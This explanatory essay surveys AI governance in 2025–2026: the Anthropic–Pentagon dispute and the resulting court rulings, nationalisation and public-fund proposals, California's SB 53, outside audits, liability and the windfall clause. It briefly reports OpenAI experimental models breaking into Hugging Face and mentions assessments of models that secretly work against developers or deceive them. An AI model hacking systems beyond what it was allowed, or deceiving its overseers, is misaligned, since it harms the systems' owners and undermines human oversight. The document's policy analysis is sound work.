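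In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. For example, American agencies can already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into a picture of each person's life.

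Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems or spy on them. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

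Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth's ban threatened far more than the contract, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell to the military. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its later third-quarter rate.

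OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater", but the deal gave the military a replacement, as one would expect from Fried and Reiter's argument about missions and competitors.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Department designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled in its favour in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company two to one.

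| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
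| Hearing Anthropic's side | The Department should have done so first | Doing so afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic's speech. There was little evidence of a real security risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Department could choose its AI suppliers, but ruled that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic.

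The D.C. Circuit appeals court was interpreting a broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also wrote that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. It didn't matter that Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in use, because the Department would need newer versions, which Anthropic also shapes.

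Both episodes look less alarming in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened while a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

Katsas's reading of "manipulate" also seems to cover every AI developer, since all of them shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the word required deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

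The two rulings are compatible because the laws differ, but the courts disagree about the government's motive. Both may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term is enough to explain why the Department stopped using Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. Anger at Anthropic's public criticism is a much better explanation for that.

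On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the California ruling too.

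### Protecting the public or claiming a veto

Anthropic's supporters see the company as standing up for people who had no part in the negotiations, such as Americans under surveillance and bystanders near autonomous weapons. Some of this support came from people with no obvious reason to take the company's side. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven when Google's staff rebelled against it, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he sympathized more with Anthropic than he had with Google in 2018 (OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026)). Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor.

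Refusing was also a commercial risk. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The publicity may have won it other customers, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed, as OpenAI did.

The government's supporters see the dispute as unelected executives overruling elected officials. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which no commander would want to do with missiles in the air.

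A column in the *Washington Examiner*, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, adds that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the phrase "all lawful purposes" therefore gave Anthropic the protection it wanted. This argument is weaker than it appears because the government's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Amodei's complaint was that the law hadn't caught up with AI.

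The word "veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power. Hegseth himself said that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to one of them. A supplier that declines a sale under those conditions isn't vetoing anything. If Claude were so far ahead of its rivals that the military couldn't manage without it, Anthropic would resemble the contractor that owns a country's nuclear weapons in Hart and colleagues' example, and Hegseth's worry would be justified.

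The Department therefore had a fair case for ending the contract but a very poor one for trying to cut Anthropic off from its other business. Neither side was well suited to decide the underlying question, because a company can drop its limits whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025, and a cabinet secretary can change policy with a memo. Congress could set rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance that would bind the military and all its suppliers.

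### Three proposals for public ownership

The dispute led more people to ask whether the state should own frontier AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can confuse as much as it clarifies. For example, the Defense Production Act might have given Hegseth control over how the military used Claude without the government owning any shares. Proposals for public ownership differ mainly in who would hold the models and who would oversee the new owner.

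| | Full nationalisation | A public fund with half the shares | A joint international laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The national government | The companies, half of which belong to the fund | The member states together |
| Who oversees the owner | Congress, courts and voters | Congress, which helps to choose the fund's commissioners | A council of member governments |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Existing shareholders, who lose half their stakes | Taxpayers in the member states |
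| Rivalry between states | Continues, with governments racing directly | Continues through the companies | Ends only if all the rivals join and stop their other projects |

### Full nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the moral case for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control, and attacks researchers who put the risk of human extinction above 10% but keep building it. He is right that this is inconsistent. But a government that took over the companies would need the same researchers, and they would be running the same risk unless it also slowed the work down.

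*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the companies only if they fail financially, and then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Schneier and Sanders think failure is possible because a new model is expensive and loses its value within months, once a better one appears.

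Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase affordable. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation and Anthropic's offer price, the two companies would together cost about $2.3 trillion. The government would also have to cover their running costs. The markets have so far shown no sign of rejecting either company, so the condition that Schneier and Sanders set has not been met.

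During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the government owned the plutonium works at Hanford, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran them for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A state can thus use a company's skills while removing nearly all of its profit. The project also shows how weak oversight can be. Secrecy kept most of Congress from knowing what it was paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Congress created a civilian commission to control the technology only after the war.

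A nationalised Anthropic would have belonged to the government that demanded "all lawful uses" in February 2026. Engineers could have resigned, but no board could have refused, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement. The courts might not have helped much. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war. Congress could reduce this danger by writing limits on military use into the law that created the laboratory. Those limits would protect the public better than a company's terms of service do.

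Consumer products raise a separate problem because a state that owned ChatGPT would run one of the largest sources of news and advice in the world. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects nationalisation to bring politicisation, cronyism and eventually a regulated monopoly. The risk of politicisation seems especially serious for a chatbot that people ask about elections.

Nationalisation would end the commercial race inside one country but not the race with other countries, which might intensify if China's government saw an American takeover of AI companies as preparation for war. Governments also find it hard to stop such programmes. The Manhattan Project, for example, began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany surrendered.

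### Owning half of the companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-off tax on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, taking half of their shares. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a public fund would hold the shares and seven commissioners would vote them. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote public safety and workers' welfare, but also "financial solvency".

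*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the fund could use a 5% annual dividend to pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But a company that is losing money, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, has no profit to pay out, so the fund would have to raise much of the sum by selling shares, along with the votes that were supposed to give the public control. If it raised the whole sum that way, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, whatever happened to share prices.

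The payments would also give voters a commercial incentive of their own. A commissioner who wanted to delay a dangerous model might have to explain to them why next year's cheque would be smaller. The commission might also be less independent of the president than it looks, since Trump dismissed members of several supposedly independent commissions in 2025.

Critics call the plan a seizure of private property that would discourage investment and push AI development abroad. The bill includes rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they would do little to stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

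A milder form of government ownership has support across the political spectrum. In August 2025, the government converted $8.9 billion in grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake with no board seats or votes, according to the newsletter *Wind of change*. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and Trump has said his economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart" on some points, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026). But Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

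A company would naturally prefer the milder version, a stake without votes, which shares the profits with the public but leaves the managers in charge. Such a stake would help people who lose their jobs to AI. However, it would give the public no additional power to stop an unsafe model, and it would give the government another reason to want the company to grow.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI project. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Each member now has one vote on its council and pays in proportion to its national income, so no single government can run it. A similar AI laboratory could answer to several governments, and an official like Hegseth could not change its rules alone.

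CERN's founding agreement also forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. This suits particle physics, where a published discovery does little harm. Given Bengio's warning about open models, a joint AI laboratory couldn't safely publish its most capable models, so it would have to keep secrets among governments that spy on one another.

CERN also spends far less than Anthropic, which spends the equivalent of CERN's annual budget, roughly $1.6 billion, in less than ten days. States could afford much more, but each might prefer to own the technology rather than share it.

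A joint laboratory would be one more competitor in the race between states if companies and national programmes carried on as before. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium whose members would ban the development of advanced AI anywhere outside it. That could end the race, but the United States and China would both have to join, open their data centres to inspection and trust the results. The consortium would also be a monopoly, with the dangers of concentrated power and no outside competitor to expose its mistakes.

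The laboratory's caution would depend heavily on its voting rules. It would tend towards caution if any major member could halt a training run, but if halting one required everyone's agreement, a single impatient government could keep it going. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that joint science doesn't remove political conflict.

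### Whom the public trusts

Americans seem to want more public control of AI but seem not to trust the government much to provide it. Two polls on the Pentagon dispute, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), found more support for Anthropic's position than for the Pentagon's. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) covers regulation. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, asked about the president's policies. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports a Verasight poll on public ownership.

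| Poll | Sample and date (2026) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight | About 1,800 people, January | "When the President makes AI policies, who do you think benefits the most?" | Big Tech 49%, ordinary consumers and families 7% |
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Whether companies may bar uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | They may 53%, the military must have full access 29% |
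| ITIF | The same | Whether penalising Anthropic is overreach or necessary for national security | Overreach 47%, necessary 29% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February to March | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | Whether they side with Anthropic or Hegseth | Nearly half side with Anthropic |
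| The Next Web | 1,690 adults, June | Whether to force AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund | Support 69% |

Respondents' opinions on Anthropic were not very firm. ITIF (2026), a memo on the first poll, notes that 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and the interviews took place two days before Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties.

Poll responses on ownership depend heavily on how the question is worded. Verasight found 69% in favour of a public fund, but a CNBC poll the next month found voters wary of government ownership of companies (Opinion Today (2026)). Perhaps people want a share of the profits but don't want politicians to manage it.

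Later polls suggest that many people would prefer someone other than the government or AI companies to be in charge. An October AP-NORC survey found little confidence in either political party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The same month, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Independent experts can write such standards without owning the companies, though only a government can enforce them.

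## Private companies under public rules: California's SB 53 and the windfall clause

Governments can also leave AI companies in private hands and change what is profitable. If concealing a danger costs more than disclosing it, even a company that cares only about money will disclose it. California tried a mild version of this in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect the following January. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it was the first American law of its kind. Another proposal, the windfall clause, would let companies earn what they can but require them to share the money if the sums became enormous.

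### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training the larger Apertus model took about a sixteenth as many. At the same rental prices, a developer would spend roughly $175 million on computing for one model before the law applied. A developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table follows the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

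| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly |
| New models | Publish basic facts, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and outsiders' part in them |
| Models used only inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
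| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| Public statements | Don't mislead people about catastrophic risk | Don't mislead people about compliance with the framework |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. SB 53 therefore does not cover flattery, hidden sponsorship or slanted answers. It does impose a kind of truthfulness standard on what companies tell the public about danger, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

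The framework rule makes a company's own promises legally binding, which gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 53 also lets them weaken a promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this law.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell their employer or a regulator about a catastrophic danger or a violation, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. An engineer on the advertising team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

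SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. Under the law's definitions, loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can easily fall outside these definitions.

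OpenAI asked California in August to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants developers to be required to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during testing. Such a rule would have entitled Hugging Face to notice.

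### What a violation costs

Large developers can be fined at most $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. At its third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

Suppose a company of Anthropic's size has a new model that would raise its revenue by 5%, and that finishing the required risk assessment would delay the release by a week. The delay would cost about $65 million in revenue. Even if the state were certain to impose the maximum fine, releasing the model early would be far more profitable. A court could count several violations, but it would need to find dozens before the fines offset much of that revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of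 general-purpose models, or about $2 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws in one document, so failing to follow it could also expose OpenAI to the larger European fine.

SB 53 probably deters companies more by giving outsiders something to check. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's promises with what it had published for its Astra models. The group alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing assessments of risks such as loss of control but did not (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation, but without the law the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise.

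Enforcement has so far relied on other laws. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and his office said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His November lawsuit, described in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), rests on more general laws. No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

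### Audits, and who can stop a release

Companies can comply with SB 53 without any outsider confirming what they publish. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law firm Steptoe notes that the final law dropped the audit requirement.

Illinois has since gone further by requiring independent verification of companies' key disclosures, according to Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more bills that California's legislature had passed. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified assessors, AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors, and SB 1119 would require independent audits of companion chatbots that children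 use. AB 1864 deals with biological threats. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it now supports, and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

At the federal level, audits are voluntary. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

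Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the objection is sound. A company could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, ask it to examine only the best ones, and truthfully announce that it had passed.

An audit can also find a serious danger that no one has the power to act on. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI, a federal testing centre, the government's main institution for frontier safety, but would not let the evaluator block a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed eight days later that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of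 models that fail its tests, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Anthropic's version would change companies' incentives more, because a failed test could cost a company all the revenue from a model.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would examine its safety work from within the company. The table draws on the published terms and on Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

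| Assessor | Task | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to help monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
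| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group takes no payment for its six weeks of work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides how much they may see. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a later sale still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

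An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that these arrangements matter a great deal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Assessing AI is much harder than measuring emissions, so an auditor who favours the company would have even more room for judgement.

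The publication terms are better than they might have been. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But its agreement would prevent it from telling the public what it found in an experimental model, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. It will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which has the power to act on them.

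OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify if assessors find that the company has overstated how safe its model is, because customers are relying on that claim in the meantime.

Critics mainly object that OpenAI promised more. Sam Altman had said in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", a promise no law requires OpenAI to keep. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to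 staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired earlier in the autumn, thinks the company is quietly abandoning the promise.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Disclosure and audits reveal danger, but they don't make a company pay for the harm it causes. Liability does, but only up to the value of the company. To get around this limit, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident small enough for the company to pay for, if the same conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to insure. These damages would account for the catastrophe that might have happened.

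The trillion-dollar firm from the earlier example had a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm and declined a $30 billion precaution that would halve that risk. Because the firm can't lose more than it is worth, others bear $90 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same faults also have a 10% chance of causing a small accident, and the precaution halves that chance too. If courts responded to a small accident with $900 billion in punitive damages, the firm would expect to pay another $90 billion. The precaution would then save the firm $50 billion in expected losses, so the firm would buy it for $30 billion.

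This depends on small accidents being fairly common. If their chance were 5%, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the firm couldn't pay. The rule could also encourage firms to prevent small accidents rather than catastrophes. A $5 billion fix that halved the chance of a small accident but did nothing about the catastrophe would save the firm $45 billion in expected damages. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. And the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, while in the example an accident that did $1 billion of harm would lead to an award 900 times as large. Legislators could help by setting the damages by statute, though constitutional limits might still apply.

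Weil would also require AI developers to carry insurance, as American nuclear operators already must. Each operator buys $500 million of private cover for a reactor, and if an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, and a similar pool might lead AI companies to demand inspections of their rivals. But the Fukushima disaster cost roughly ten times what the American pool could pay. Five AI companies worth $1 trillion each could pay only half of a $10 trillion loss, even if they gave up everything they owned. Insurers also base premiums on past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes to base them on.

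### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues consider the possibility that one AI company might someday earn a noticeable share of the world's income. They propose that companies sign a binding contract, well before that happens, to give away part of any such profit for the good of humanity. The share given away rises in bands, like income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The rates below are the paper's illustration. The dollar amounts assume a world economy of $120 trillion and a company with a profit of $3 trillion.

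| Profit as a share of world output | Band in dollars | Rate | The company gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

The company gives $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit. A company with $200 billion in profit, more than almost any company has ever earned in a year, would owe only $800 million.

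Companies might sign because the promise costs them little now. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $3 trillion in some future year, its expected payment for that year is $3.7 billion, and in return it immediately gains goodwill from employees, governments and the public. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that American corporate law would probably let directors make this trade. Shareholders would be much harder to persuade once the company had earned the money.

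A windfall clause could be hard to enforce. A company that earned 10% of the world's income might be powerful enough to ignore a court, or might have moved the profits to a subsidiary that never signed the clause. OpenAI's profit caps resembled a windfall clause, and the company negotiated their removal before they had cost investors anything. No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause.

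### Taxes and public funds

Ordinary taxes would raise more than the clause in most cases. At the American federal rate of 21%, the company with a $3 trillion profit would owe $630 billion before deductions. The clause would take as large a share only once profits reached about $13 trillion, or 11% of world output. The clause's main advantage is that the money does not have to stay in one country.

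| Scheme | When it starts to pay | Who would benefit | Does the public get votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | When profit exceeds 0.1% of world output | Humanity, through whoever distributes the money | No |
| Corporate tax | When the company makes a taxable profit | The country that taxes it | No |
| "Token tax", which Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 | With the first sale, at perhaps 3% of revenue | The country that taxes it | No |
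| Bernie Sanders's public fund (2026) | When the fund receives dividends or sells shares | Americans | Yes, half of the shares |

A tax on revenue would raise money long before anyone earned a windfall. It would have taken about $510 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 and nearly doubled its operating loss. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would also spread the gains from AI, but like Sanders's fund, it was designed for one country's citizens.

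*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. The $370.8 billion from the example would give each of them about $530. The paper also considers sharing computing power and access to AI systems, which could help poorer countries build their own industries but might spread dangerous capabilities. Money carries less of that risk, though a powerful country could still threaten to withhold it.

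None of these schemes does much to change how companies earn their profits. Suppose a flattering chatbot would earn $100 billion and a candid one $90 billion. If the company gives away 20% of its profit, it keeps $80 billion with the flattering chatbot and $72 billion with the candid one, so it still prefers flattery. The windfall clause's rising rates, however, make enormous gambles slightly less attractive, because the company keeps a smaller share of a very large win. Sharing can also change behaviour if it comes with conditions. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering benefits to countries that comply with safety protocols, and a government could similarly tax companies less if they pass independent tests.

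### Whether large companies write the rules for themselves

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of such a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If he is right, safety rules are a way for rich companies to burden competitors that can't afford lawyers and auditors.

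SB 53 is a poor example of this. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The analysis also lists the state's Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry association as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. These groups represent many of the largest technology companies, so their opposition would be strange if the law mainly protected those companies. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but in 2025 it asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead.

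The thresholds also spare most small companies. If full compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. A medium-sized challenger would be at a noticeable disadvantage, but a start-up would pay little or nothing. Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and warns against entrenching incumbents. Entrenchment would be a more serious concern under a system of government approval like the one Anthropic proposes, because established companies would know the officials and the tests, and a newcomer could run out of money while waiting for approval.

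Large companies may gain more from weak rules than from strict ones. In July 2026, Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Congress had passed no law requiring such reviews. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The companies disagree about regulation, but both sides can spend far more to influence it than the people an accident would harm.

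A regulator can also come to depend on a company without being bribed. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI companies similarly know more about their systems than any government does. One remedy is to pay for public experts with a levy on developers, as the central fund in Gujarat paid for auditors. At 0.1% of revenue, the levy would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone.
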